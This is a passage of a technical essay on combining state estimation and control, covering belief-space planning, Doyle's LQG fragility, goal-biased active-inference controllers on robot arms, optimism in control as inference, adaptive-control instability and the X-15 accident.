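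A driver passing a van parked at the kerb faces the same kind of choice. Suppose someone is standing half a metre beyond the van's front corner, partly hidden by it. If the car's camera is 1 metre out from the side of the van and 10 metres short of that corner, it can see only 5 centimetres behind the line of the van's side where the person is standing. If the camera is 2 metres out and 5 metres short, it can see 20 centimetres, perhaps enough to show a shoulder. Speed also matters, because the car covers the last 5 metres in half a second at 10 metres per second but takes a full second at 5 metres per second. At the lower speed, the camera captures twice as many images from the best viewpoints, and the car's braking distance is only a quarter as long.

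A certainty-equivalent planner would give no weight to the better view. It might slow down because of a handwritten rule, but not to gain information.

Corva's result is also relevant to active inference. He reports that Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved that, under linear-Gaussian assumptions, the information term in expected free energy is the same for every action that simply adds to the motion. In that setting, the supposedly integrated system behaves like a Kalman filter connected to a separate goal-seeking controller, and its objective does not favor exploration. The objective does favor exploration when the noise depends on position.

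Corva simulated two active-inference programs with the same architecture and objective but different models of the sensor. They ran in a maze where one of two arms held a reward, and a cue in the arm both initially favoured indicated which arm was right. The program whose model included the position-dependent noise read the cue and crossed to the other arm, while the one that assumed fixed noise stayed where it was. This is one constructed task, but it suggests that combining estimation and control does not make a system look before it acts unless its model represents where looking helps. Corva's filter is an approximation, because exact beliefs under such noise are not Gaussian, and he leaves open whether exact beliefs would show the same effect.

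### Planning on a belief

Kreidl's split between a filter that computes the full belief and a separate planner loses nothing if the model is known, even when there is a dual effect. The dual effect can make planning on a single estimate fail, but it doesn't require estimation and control to share one model or network.

The planner then treats the belief itself as the state. Bayer, Ben Naamia and colleagues (2025), in *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control*, describe this step as turning a partly observed problem into a fully observed one. The system may not know where a pedestrian is, but it knows its own belief exactly. In discrete time the lowest achievable cost from a belief b is

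J(b) = min over u of { E[immediate cost] + E[J(b′)] },

where b′ is the belief after the next measurement. The planner does not know what it will measure, but it can work out how likely each reading is and how Bayes' rule would change the belief.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that someone is behind the van. The penalty is 100 for hitting that person, 1 for crawling past safely, and 0 for passing at normal speed if nobody is there. The car can also move out to look, for a penalty of 0.3. This reveals a hidden person 95 percent of the time, with no false alarms.

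A planner that receives only the guess "nobody" passes at normal speed, at an expected cost of 0.02 × 100 = 2. A planner that receives the belief but takes no account of future measurements compares 2 with 1 and crawls. If the planner also considers what it could learn, it looks first. It then crawls if it sees someone and otherwise passes, for an expected cost of

0.3 + 0.02 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.42.

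This plan has the lowest penalty, and it needs only a filter that computes the probability and a planner that models how looking would change it. The figures are invented. The plan's collision risk of one in a thousand is far too high for a real street, and it results from the penalties given to the planner.

Unlike the controller in the LQG problem, a belief-space planner needs a model of the sensors to predict what it might learn. In the lane-keeping example, a worse camera left K unchanged, but here a camera that misses more people would make looking less valuable, and engineers would have to plan again. The two parts are still separate programs, but the planner's team now has to account for the camera. A single shared model has an advantage here, because two copies of the sensor model can become inconsistent when one team updates its own.

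The interface also has to pass the whole belief to the planner. Suppose a child has run behind one of two parked vans and is equally likely to be behind either. If the filter outputs only a separate probability of 50 percent for each van, it omits the fact that exactly one child is hidden. When the first van is found to hide nobody, the probability for the second should rise to 100 percent, but a planner that treats the two probabilities as independent leaves it at 50. Real interfaces usually simplify beliefs in some such way, and the exact result does not quantify how much this degrades control.

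The belief can also include unknown quantities such as the grip of the brakes, which makes learning them part of estimation. Testing the brakes then becomes useful for planning. This works only if the model describes the world correctly, as the collision in Chen and colleagues' simulation showed.

### Controllers that do not share what they know

Passing a belief is enough when one controller receives and retains all the measurements. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen gave a small example of what can happen when this condition does not hold.

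A first controller sees a random number x₀ and may shift it by u₁ at a cost. A second controller sees the shifted number x₁ = x₀ + u₁ only through noise and has to guess it. The total cost is

k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²,

where u₂ is the guess and k sets the price of shifting. Everything is linear, quadratic and Gaussian, so one might expect the best strategies to be linear. Witsenhausen proved that they need not be.

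Let x₀ have a standard deviation of 5 and the noise a standard deviation of 1, and let k be 0.2. The best pair of linear strategies has a total cost of about 0.96. But the first controller can use the state to send a message to the second, by moving every positive x₀ to 5 and every negative x₀ to −5. The second controller then only has to tell 5 from −5, which it can do almost without error, and the total cost falls to about 0.40.

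The problem is difficult because the second controller does not see what the first one saw. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) explains that dynamic programming in its usual form therefore does not apply. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) adds that the search for the best strategies is non-convex, so a method that improves a strategy in small steps can get stuck at a poor one. Researchers are still studying this small problem, and *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (2026) extends it to more stages.

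Bayer and colleagues cite the counterexample among cases where certainty equivalence fails, but Corva is right to distinguish it from the dual effect, because it requires two controllers with different information. This would arise in a car if the steering and braking programs each used their own sensors and could not exchange readings. Engineers can usually avoid it by letting both programs read the same data. Two cars from different makers at a junction may have no way to share data, and a car that edges forward to show it intends to go is communicating through its movement. The counterexample is therefore a reason to avoid modules that make decisions without sharing information, but not a reason to merge an estimator with the controller it serves.

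### An optimal controller with no safety margin

Even where the separation theorem applies perfectly, the best controller can be dangerously fragile. Engineers measure fragility by stability margins, the amounts by which a real system can differ from its model before the controller makes it unstable. A linear-quadratic controller that measures the whole state has large margins. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, it keeps the system stable even if the system's response to commands falls to half of what the model predicts or rises without limit. It also tolerates a phase lag of up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle.

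No similar guarantee holds once a Kalman filter supplies the state, though many engineers had hoped for one. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) gives a counterexample with only two state variables. With moderate design weights, the system becomes unstable if the actuator responds about 6 percent more strongly than the model predicts. With larger weights, this tolerance shrinks towards zero, and when both weights are 10,000 it is about 0.01 percent.

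The cause lies in the cancellation that made separation possible. If the real response to a command is m times what the filter expects, the error follows

de/dt = (A − LC)e + (m − 1)Bu + w − Lv.

The command appears in the equation unless m is exactly 1, so each command disturbs the estimate, which then determines the next command. The simple lane-keeping car is stable for every positive m, but Doyle's system is unstable for some values, so engineers have to check each design.

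The separate filter and controller are the unique optimum for the LQG problem, so a jointly optimised controller that solved the same problem perfectly would issue the same commands and be just as fragile. The fragility is therefore not an argument for joint design. Both designs minimise average cost on the assumption that the model is exact. Safety also depends on how the system behaves when the model is somewhat wrong, which the cost does not account for.

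Control engineers later found that they could often recover much of the lost margin by designing the filter as if the actuator were much noisier than it is. This makes the estimate worse on average. It also requires tuning the filter to suit the controller, so a robust design loses some of the independence that the theorem allows.

### Solving the joint problem approximately

The equation for J(b) describes the best plan, but Kreidl calls the computation needed to solve it typically prohibitive. Suppose a pedestrian is in one of ten places and the planner records each probability in steps of 1 percent. The planner then needs a value for each of about 4 trillion possible beliefs. With continuous positions and speeds, the number of beliefs is infinite. Bayer and colleagues say the problem is intractable apart from special cases, such as when the system has a finite number of states or when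 a few numbers describe the belief completely.

Their own method represents the belief as a set of simulated states. It runs many trajectories, fits a function to the resulting costs, uses that function to choose better actions, and repeats. To limit computation, the function depends only on the most recent measurements. In their examples, including a nonlinear one, choosing actions that improve the measurements was beneficial. The method finds plans that are good compared with similar ones, but a very different plan might be better.

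For linear systems with constraints and bounded errors, Houska replaces the probability distribution with the set of all states that are still possible. If a sensor is wrong by at most 1 metre, for example, the position lies in an interval 2 metres wide. A command shifts the interval without changing its width. Houska proves more generally that the control law can't affect the set's shape or size. Engineers can therefore predict the shape and size first, then choose commands that respect the constraints for every state in the set. For suitable limits and error bounds, this approximation is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably. So a separation principle still holds with constraints, but it doesn't cover the parked van, where the interval's width depends on where the car goes.

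Robots have used simpler versions for years. Corva describes belief roadmaps, which plan routes through areas where the sensors work well. Other researchers extend model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short distance ahead and replans at every step, so that its plans also reduce uncertainty. *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) applies this to systems whose behaviour changes with operating conditions. Deliberate exploration can be dangerous, since a car that brakes hard to test its grip may be hit from behind. Work such as *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) and *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) studies how to explore safely.

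### What the three positions can take from this

The case for modular designs doesn't depend on certainty equivalence. Even when actions change what the car can see, a separate filter and planner can match the best possible controller, given a correct model, a complete belief and enough computing time. But the theorem doesn't justify an interface that passes a list of objects without probabilities, and the planner's team must still understand the sensors.

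Supporters of a single belief model are right that planning should take account of future measurements. Their strongest argument is that one model keeps the planner's assumptions about the sensors consistent with the filter's, and that approximating one problem may be easier than coordinating two approximations. An end-to-end network could also learn to slow down beside vans without computing any belief, if its training rewarded this or showed enough drivers doing it, but the theory does not predict whether it would.

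Doyle's result is the most useful one for those who want a checker, because it shows that a controller can be optimal for its model and still need something else to protect it from errors in that model. But a checker that changes commands can also cause estimation errors, unless the estimator receives the command that the car actually carried out. Suppose the network proposes to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and the checker makes the car brake at 3 metres per second squared instead. If the estimator receives the proposed command, it predicts the wrong motion. After half a second without a correcting measurement, its speed estimate is 2 metres per second too high and its position estimate is half a metre too far forward.

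## How a goal can distort the state estimate in a shared model

In some shared models, the goal is one of the inputs to the state estimate, so the error it causes persists however many measurements arrive. An estimator that receives the wrong command, by contrast, can usually recover over the next few measurements. An early sign of this problem was Baltieri and Buckley's active-inference controller, which brought a block to its target even though its estimates were very inaccurate. Engineers have since studied the same kind of controller on robot arms, which may work within reach of people.

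### A belief halfway to the goal

*Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2022) analyses the standard active-inference controller for robot arms. The sensor part of the controller's model, p(y | x), gives the probability of a reading y when a joint is at angle x. The other part is a prior, p(x), which describes a joint that is already moving smoothly towards its goal, μ_g. In an ordinary filter, the prior comes from the previous estimate and the last command instead.

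For one joint with one sensor, the variational free energy that the controller minimises is

F = ½ [(y − μ)²/σ_y + (μ′ − (μ_g − μ))²/σ_μ] + constant,

where μ is the believed angle and μ′ the believed speed. The variances σ_y and σ_μ set how much the controller trusts the sensor and the prior. The first term penalises a belief that disagrees with the sensor, and the second penalises one that disagrees with the assumed motion towards the goal. At the minimum the slope of F with respect to μ is zero, so

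(y − μ)/σ_y = (μ′ − μ_g + μ)/σ_μ,

and therefore

μ = (σ_μ·y + σ_y·μ_g − σ_y·μ′) / (σ_μ + σ_y).

Suppose an obstacle holds the joint at y = 0 while its goal is 1 radian. With equal variances and a believed speed of zero, the believed angle is 0.5 radians, even though the sensor works perfectly and has read 0 throughout. The goal acts like a second sensor that has equal weight and always shows the arm at its goal.

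The formula matches a collision that Baioumy and colleagues simulated. The sensor read −0.355 radians and the goal was −0.2, but the estimated position settled at −0.304, with an estimated speed of 0.053 radians per second. The position estimate was about 3 degrees off, and the speed estimate had the blocked arm moving towards its goal.

The bias is deliberate, because the controller uses it to move the arm. The motor command u changes at the rate

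du/dt = −κ [(y − μ)/σ_y + (y′ − μ′)/σ_y′],

where y′ is the measured speed, σ_y′ its variance, and κ a gain. If the beliefs matched the readings, both differences would be zero and the command would never change. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference*, describe this trade-off in terms of a time constant, which sets how quickly the model expects the arm to approach its goal. For the blocked joint, a time constant of 3 seconds gives a belief of 0.1, while a third of a second gives 0.9. A very long time constant leaves a pure estimator that does not control the arm at all. A very short one leaves a PID controller whose "belief" is simply the goal.

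The error always makes the situation look closer to the goal than it is. Suppose a car used this kind of belief to hold its lane, and a checker stopped the car whenever it was more than 30 centimetres from the centre. If a crosswind pushed the car 40 centimetres off centre, the belief would put it only 20 centimetres off, and a checker that relied on the same belief would not stop the car.

### Healthy sensors that look faulty

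Engineers often detect a broken sensor by comparing its reading with the expected value and raising an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. Active inference already computes these differences, called prediction errors, but when the belief is biased, the healthy sensor on the blocked joint shows an error of 0.5 radians for as long as the obstacle stays there.

A new goal can also look like a fault. In a 2021 simulation by Baioumy and colleagues, a joint moved through three targets, and its prediction errors rose sharply when the target changed, although every sensor was working. Suppose the target moves by 0.4 radians and the belief settles before the arm moves. With equal variances, the prediction error is 0.2 radians, while the joint-angle sensors in their fault simulation had noise of only 0.001 radians. The group's earlier fault detector avoided such false alarms with a very high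 threshold, which also makes small faults hard to detect.

A false alarm can make the estimate worse. After an alarm, the scheme sets the suspect sensor's precision (the inverse of its variance) to zero, so the controller stops using it. If the blocked joint had no other sensor, its estimated position would then move all the way to the goal. A camera would limit this error. But the standard controller computes its command by adding one term per sensor, so dropping a sensor also removes part of the control law.

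### An arm that keeps pushing

While the obstacle holds the joint, the prediction error stays constant and the command keeps growing. If the command grows by 2 newton-metres per second, three seconds of contact add 6 newton-metres. After the obstacle disappears, the position term does not start to reduce the command until the joint has passed its goal, so the arm overshoots.

Control engineers call this windup. It can affect any controller with an integral term, even a PID controller with an exact measurement of the arm's position, so an accurate estimate alone does not prevent it. The usual remedy is to cap the integral term. The standard active-inference controller has no separate term to cap, because its whole command is an integral.

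Baioumy and colleagues compared this controller with a repaired version, the "unbiased" controller, running each on 100 simulated reaching tasks with a two-joint arm. In one set of trials, an obstacle blocked the arm at a random moment in the first three seconds and stayed for one to three seconds. The averages were as follows, with angles converted to degrees.

| Controller | Obstacle | Error in estimated angle | Overshoot | Settling time |
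|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 2.4° | 0.12% | 3.70 s |
| Unbiased | No | 0.025° | 8.44% | 5.15 s |
| Standard | Yes | 9.7° | 43.90% | 5.04 s |
| Unbiased | Yes | 0.028° | 11.65% | 5.86 s |

With an obstacle, the standard controller's estimates were more than 300 times less accurate and its overshoot was nearly four times as large. Without an obstacle, it moved the arm better, settling sooner, hardly overshooting, and finishing closer to the target. An engineer who tested only unobstructed movements would probably have preferred it. The overshoot figures also depend on how the researchers tuned each controller and capped the integral term, so they don't measure the effect of the biased belief alone.

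The researchers then ran both controllers on a Franka Emika Panda, a real arm with seven joints. A person pushed, pulled and held the arm while each controller worked to keep it in position. The standard controller overshot strongly, and the unbiased one stayed well behaved. The arm is meant to work alongside people in a shop, handling delicate goods such as fruit.

In a second test, the arm had to follow a smooth wave, and the standard controller never caught up with it, partly because its model accepts a target position but no target speed. More aggressive tuning might have reduced the lag but caused larger overshoots after a collision. For each hardware test, the researchers show the curves of a single joint and give no averages over repeated trials. The tests show that the effect occurs on a real arm, but its typical size there is unknown.

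### Moving the goal to the action

The unbiased controller adds the command to the model as a variable of its own:

p(x, u, y) = p(u | x) p(y | x) p(x).

The prior p(x) now centres on a prediction x̂, which the controller computes from its last belief by assuming that the joint keeps its speed. The goal appears only in p(u | x), which describes the command the controller should give in each state. Its average can follow any ordinary control law, such as a push proportional to the remaining distance. The belief settles at

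μ_x = (σ_x·y + σ_y·x̂) / (σ_x + σ_y),

where σ_x is the variance of the prediction. For the blocked joint, the reading and the prediction are both 0, so the belief is 0 and the healthy sensor shows no error.

The system still minimises a single free energy, so estimation and control share an objective. But the goal no longer feeds back into the estimate that the control law uses, as with a Kalman filter and a separate regulator. This also let Baioumy and colleagues prove that the belief and the command converge, which no one had yet proved for the standard controller.

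The researchers correctly argue that the biased estimate and the windup come from the design of the standard controller and are not inherent in active inference. The definition of free energy doesn't require a goal in the prior over the present state, and their own controller works without one. De Vries's planner also places preferences on future states. The standard controller's failures are therefore not evidence against belief models in general. They do suggest that engineers still have to design interfaces when they use a single objective, because the researchers fixed the problem by deciding which variables may influence which others.

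Some supporters see a possible advantage in the bias. Lanillos, Meo and colleagues (2021), in *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents*, suggest that a robot could use a very simple model if its actions make the model's predictions come true, and that it might then need far less data. This is plausible for a robot's own arm, which usually goes where its motors push it. It is a bad approach for a car that must avoid pedestrians, because driving as if the road were empty does not remove the people on it.

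The repair can also fail if engineers add a preference for small commands, which Baioumy and colleagues suggest as a way to save effort. Their formula for the unbiased belief assumes that the command settles exactly at the value given by the control law. With the extra preference, the command settles at a compromise between that value and a smaller one, and the remaining difference from the control law's value enters the slope of F with respect to the belief. In the blocked-joint example, with a proportional control law and with the gain and all variances equal to 1, minimising the whole of F then gives a belief of 0.2 instead of 0. The control law would give a small command if the arm were already near its goal, so the preference for small commands acts as evidence that the arm is near its goal. Engineers who notice the problem can leave the difference between the command and the control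 law's value out of the belief update.

### Recovery from a frozen encoder

The main safety argument for these controllers is that they can keep working after losing a sensor. Baioumy and colleagues tested this in 2021 on a simulated arm with two joints. It had encoders (sensors that measure joint angles), speed sensors and a camera pointed at the end of the arm. The arm moved to one target and then towards a second. After 8 seconds, during the second movement, the first joint's encoder began repeating its last reading.

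Without recovery, the controller blended the frozen reading with the camera's correct one, and the first joint stopped 0.167 radians, or nearly 10 degrees, from its target. With recovery, the controller began to ignore the encoder 60 milliseconds after the fault, and the joint stopped within 0.003 radians of its target. In a second test, the researchers shifted the camera's reading by 4 centimetres, compared with its normal noise of 1 centimetre. Recovery reduced the first joint's final error from 0.017 to 0.0002 radians.

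The controller recovers from the fault with one shared objective and needs no backup controller. But the researchers could not find the faulty sensor from the shared free energy alone, because a fault in one sensor disturbs the prediction errors of all of them. They therefore ran two more estimators, one that used only the sensors in the joints and one that used only the camera, and located the fault by comparing the separate estimates.

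Their alarm threshold guarantees that the probability of a false alarm in any one check is at most α, a number engineers choose. This holds whatever the shape of the noise, if the engineers know its average and spread. At 1,000 checks a second, an α of one in a thousand would still permit one false alarm a second on average. The true rate should be much lower with well-behaved noise, but this is not guaranteed. *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference* (2021) replaces this threshold with a stochastic decision boundary, using sensor precisions that the robot learns as it works. In the standard controller, the biased belief also distorts those precisions.

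The 2021 results do not show how much the repair itself contributed, because they compare the unbiased controller with and without recovery. According to Lanillos and colleagues, the standard controller had already recovered from frozen encoders and misaligned cameras in simulation, so the ability to recover came before the repair. The unbiased belief allows a tighter threshold without triggering an alarm whenever the goal changes.

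Lanillos and colleagues also report that the standard controller did much better than an established adaptive controller at picking up and placing objects of unknown weight, and that engineers moved it from simulation to a real arm without retuning it. A related design that learned from camera images kept the Panda's hand closer to its target than the factory controller did when researchers raised the gravity setting to Jupiter's.

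Some of this robustness probably comes from the same mechanism that causes the windup. A heavy box and a person's hand can both hold an arm below its target, and integral control makes the arm push harder against either. To treat them differently, the controller needs more information, such as a touch sensor's readings, or a limit on how hard it may push.

Recent work on robots has mostly moved to other designs. In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025), a real robot learns a model of its surroundings and compresses long sequences of movements into a few abstract actions, because scoring every possible sequence would take too long. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (2025) brings back modules within active inference by giving a robot's wheeled base and arm separate models that exchange predictions and prediction errors.

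In *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots* (2026), a humanoid robot learns to grasp and lift a red cylinder while a human tutor intervenes. The robot adjusts its behaviour to the intervention as it happens, rather than treating it only as a disturbance to overcome. *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (2025) cites the fault-tolerance result to support its own method but does not retest it. The 2022 Panda trial, run by the group that designed the repair, still appears to be the main hardware comparison of the standard and unbiased controllers.

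### Optimism about chance events

A goal can also distort what a system expects to happen next. This problem arises in control as inference, a family of methods that turn planning into a question about probabilities. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds to each time step a variable O that equals 1 if the step went well, with

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)),

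where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and is never positive. The planner assumes that every O equals 1 and works out which actions would then be most probable. If each action has only one possible result, this is sound, and the path with the highest total reward gets the highest probability.

It goes wrong when chance plays a part. The value of an action then becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))],

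where V(s′) is the value of the next state s′ and E is the average over the possible next states. The exponential makes very bad outcomes almost disappear from that average.

Take the parked van from the previous section, with its 2 percent chance that someone steps out and its penalties of 100 for a collision and 1 for crawling past. The ordinary expected value of passing at speed was −2, so crawling was better. The formula instead gives

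log(0.98 × e⁰ + 0.02 × e⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ −0.02,

which is better than −1, so the planner prefers to pass at speed. Raising the penalty for a collision to a million would not change its preference, because the collision term is already almost zero.

The planner misuses the assumption of success. If the car passes at speed and all goes well, almost certainly nobody stepped out, and Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a pedestrian from 2 percent to less than one in 10⁴⁵. This inference is correct for a trip that has already gone well, but the planner applies it to a trip that has not happened yet. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the calculation as assuming that the next state will "conspire" to bring about a good outcome. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) notes that the result resembles a known kind of risk-seeking control but is not identical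 to it.

Levine's correction is to let the assumption of success change the actions and nothing else. He restricts the search to distributions of the form

q(τ) = p(s₁) × Π p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) q(a_t | s_t),

where τ is a whole sequence of states and actions, and Π means that one multiplies the terms for every step. The starting state and the dynamics, meaning the way the world responds to actions, keep their true probabilities, and the planner may adjust only q(a | s). The value of an action becomes

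Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

which gives −2 for passing at speed and −1 for crawling. This is variational inference again, with a restriction chosen for a purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly calls the optimism an artefact of exact inference. A better approximation to the exact answer would be more dangerous here.

The corrected planner still passes at speed 27 percent of the time, because these methods sample actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). Engineers can reduce the randomness by scaling up all the rewards. With rewards ten times as large, the corrected planner passes at speed about once in 22,000 trips. The uncorrected planner passes at speed on nearly every trip, because scaling makes crawling look worse and leaves the collision term near zero.

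A simpler way to learn from success is to copy the actions taken on trips that went well. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this method from control as inference because the method updates an existing policy directly from observed successes. The actual frequency of success then limits the optimism, but the update can be small. If drivers pass the van at speed on half of their trips and crawl past it on the other half, fast passes still make up 49.5 percent of the trips without a collision.

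Active inference needs the same precaution. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) points out that the designer must set the belief about the next state equal to what the dynamics predict. Otherwise the agent plans as if it could change the dynamics to avoid bad outcomes, and its policies typically become risk-seeking. De Vries's formula for G is compatible with this rule because it predicts the future under each policy before comparing it with the preferred future.

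Engineers can test a belief model for both problems by replaying the same measurements and commands with a different goal. The belief about the present and the probability of each chance event after a given action should both stay the same. An end-to-end network may have no readable belief to compare, which makes the test harder to apply. Neither derivation predicts whether training such a network to make progress past parked vans would also make it less sensitive to signs that someone is behind them.

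## What changes when the system keeps learning in operation

Engineers can test whether a belief model is biased by replaying old measurements with a different goal. If the model keeps learning in operation, they have to keep repeating the test because its parameters keep changing.

### Fixed and changing parameters

Engineers usually freeze a driving network's parameters before they test and install it, and Tesla's account of its own work fits this pattern. The car still updates its estimates of its surroundings as it drives, but the network learns nothing more until the next release.

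Public documents do not make clear which cars also adjust some parameters on the road, such as an estimate of tyre grip. The rules seem written for software that people change. Glama's copy of UN Regulation No. 156 defines a software update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version, including any change of configuration parameters. Changes that a car makes to its own parameters do not fit this definition well.

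The UN rules of June 2026 require a safety case and credible testing, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). A maker whose cars kept learning would presumably have to argue that every version the learning could produce was safe. The rules are legally still a draft. The UN will treat them as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of their notification (United Nations, 2026).

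The clearest documented cases of learning in operation come from NASA, which flew an adaptive controller on the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s and another on a Moon rocket in 2022. Both adjusted only a few controller gains, a very modest kind of learning that can still fail badly.

The difficulty is a feedback loop in which the system's actions determine what data it collects, the data change its model, and the changed model determines the next actions. Suppose a car's model underestimates the strength of its brakes, so the car brakes early and gently. Gentle braking provides little information about grip (another example of the dual effect), so the estimate may stay low long after a mechanic has replaced the brake pads.

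### How good control hides the gain

Consider a car that corrects its position in the lane once a second. Let x be its distance from the centre, u the sideways movement it commands, and b the car's true response to a command. Then

x_{t+1} = x_t + b·u_t.

The car does not know b, so it uses an estimate b̂ and commands u = −x/b̂. This gives

x_{t+1} = (1 − b/b̂)·x_t.

If the estimate b̂ is right, one correction brings the car to the centre. If b̂ is less than half of b, each correction overshoots the centre by more than the error it was meant to remove, so the car swings from side to side, farther each time.

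On a calm day the car soon settles at the centre, where the command is zero and the car does not move. The data then give 0 = b × 0, which is true for every b. To identify a parameter, a learner needs commands that keep varying enough to reveal the system's response, a condition control theorists call persistent excitation, but a good controller removes that variation.

Now let the true b be 1, and let a steady crosswind push the car 10 centimetres to the right every second. The car settles into a constant leftward command that cancels the wind. A learner whose model has no term for wind observes a steering command and no movement, and concludes that the steering is weak. A common rule for updating the estimate is

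b̂ ← b̂ + u(Δx − b̂u) / (1 + u²),

where Δx is the observed movement. With Δx = 0 and a command of 0.1 metres, each update divides b̂ by 1.01. After 70 seconds the estimate has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

The car rests 0.1 × b̂ metres from the centre, so its error shrinks from 10 centimetres to 5 as the estimate gets worse. An engineer who watched only the car's position would think the control was improving. Once the estimate reaches 0.4, any disturbance grows by half with each correction. If the estimate stayed there, a disturbance of 1 centimetre would grow to 58 centimetres after ten corrections. But the large swings finally show how strongly the car responds, so the estimate rises and the car settles down. Then the wind starts to pull the estimate down again.

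Engineers call these episodes bursting. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces reports of them back to 1977 and gives the same two conditions, a lack of persistent excitation and disturbances. Adding a wind term to the model does not solve the problem by itself, because with a constant command and no movement, a response of 0.4 and a wind of 4 centimetres fit the data as well as the true values do.

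### Rohrs's counterexample

By 1980 control theorists had proved that certain adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs assumed that the real system matched the form of the model. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodelled Dynamics*, by Charles Rohrs and colleagues (1985), showed that such controllers could become unstable when the real system contained fast dynamics that the model left out. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) cites similar examples from 1979 onwards, including some in which an unfavourable disturbance alone causes instability.

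A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the model is dx/dt = −x + u and the controller applies u = −kx. In the model every positive gain k is stable, and a larger one removes errors faster, so a designer might let the controller raise k whenever it measures an error:

dk/dt = γx².

Because x² is never negative, k can never fall. If the real actuator delays each command through two lags of 0.05 seconds each, the loop is unstable for any k above about 44. If sensor noise keeps the average of the measured x² at 0.01 and γ is 1, k climbs from zero to that limit in about 73 minutes, although nothing about the system has changed.

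Engineers responded by modifying the update rule. A dead zone stops the learning when noise alone could explain the error. Leakage pulls the parameter back towards a chosen value. In the example, subtracting 0.001k from the right-hand side makes k settle at 10, though it also pulls k down when the system needs a high gain. Projection keeps the parameter within fixed bounds. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that many of these modifications originally served to make controllers robust to unmodelled dynamics.

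Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) write in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that most of the early answers to Rohrs held only locally or qualitatively, and often relied on persistent excitation. They prove that projection keeps the whole system bounded for any reference signal, provided the plant has one state variable and the unmodelled dynamics belong to a class that includes Rohrs's. A bounded system can still oscillate, so the result does not guarantee good control.

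### The X-15 accident

The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space, where its tail surfaces had almost nothing to push against. The third X-15 carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which compared the aircraft's rotation with the rotation the pilot had asked for and moved the tail in proportion to the difference. No single value of that proportion, called the gain, suited the whole flight, so the MH-96 adjusted it as the aircraft flew. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until the system began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then varied it to keep the oscillation small.

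The oscillation served as a test signal, but looseness in the mechanical linkage could hide it. In quiet flight the gain then drifted above the safe limit, and the aircraft shook briefly once it moved enough to take up the slack, much like the car in the crosswind. On two flights, large commands saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose too far and the pilot briefly lost control in roll. NASA still judged the aircraft superior to the two fixed-gain X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, largely because the MH-96 damped unwanted motion earlier during re-entry.

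On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft up for its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what happened in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had tested the motor for high altitude. Adams reported warning lights and the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, but ground control kept reassuring him until 36 seconds before he reported a spin. The aircraft had been drifting to the right. His main instrument had two display modes, and his commands suggest that he mistook one for the other.

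The X-15 came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to drive the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation, so the adaptive controller was a direct cause. They conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Adams was supposed to switch the MH-96 off when he took manual control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. NASA (2015) adds that engineers had considered the oscillation benign within its own subsystem. It became deadly in combination with other failures, as Leveson's account of accidents would predict.

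The accident is strong evidence against a controller that works at the edge of instability and can fail to detect its own test signal, but much weaker evidence against adaptation in general. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe it in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control, although few crewed vehicles have had such a system. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the failure in simulation and found that a later adaptive design recovered under the same conditions.

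Fixed controllers also fail when their models are wrong. In 1995 a Conestoga rocket was lost because engineers had misjudged the frequency at which it would bend. Its steering system reacted to the bending until the hydraulic fluid ran out. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the losses that an adaptive controller might have prevented.

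Their own design, for NASA's Space Launch System, keeps a conventional controller and multiplies its commands by an adaptive gain k. Leaving out its limits and simplifying its filter, k follows

(1/c)·dk/dt = K_e·y_e − K_s·y_s − (k − 1).

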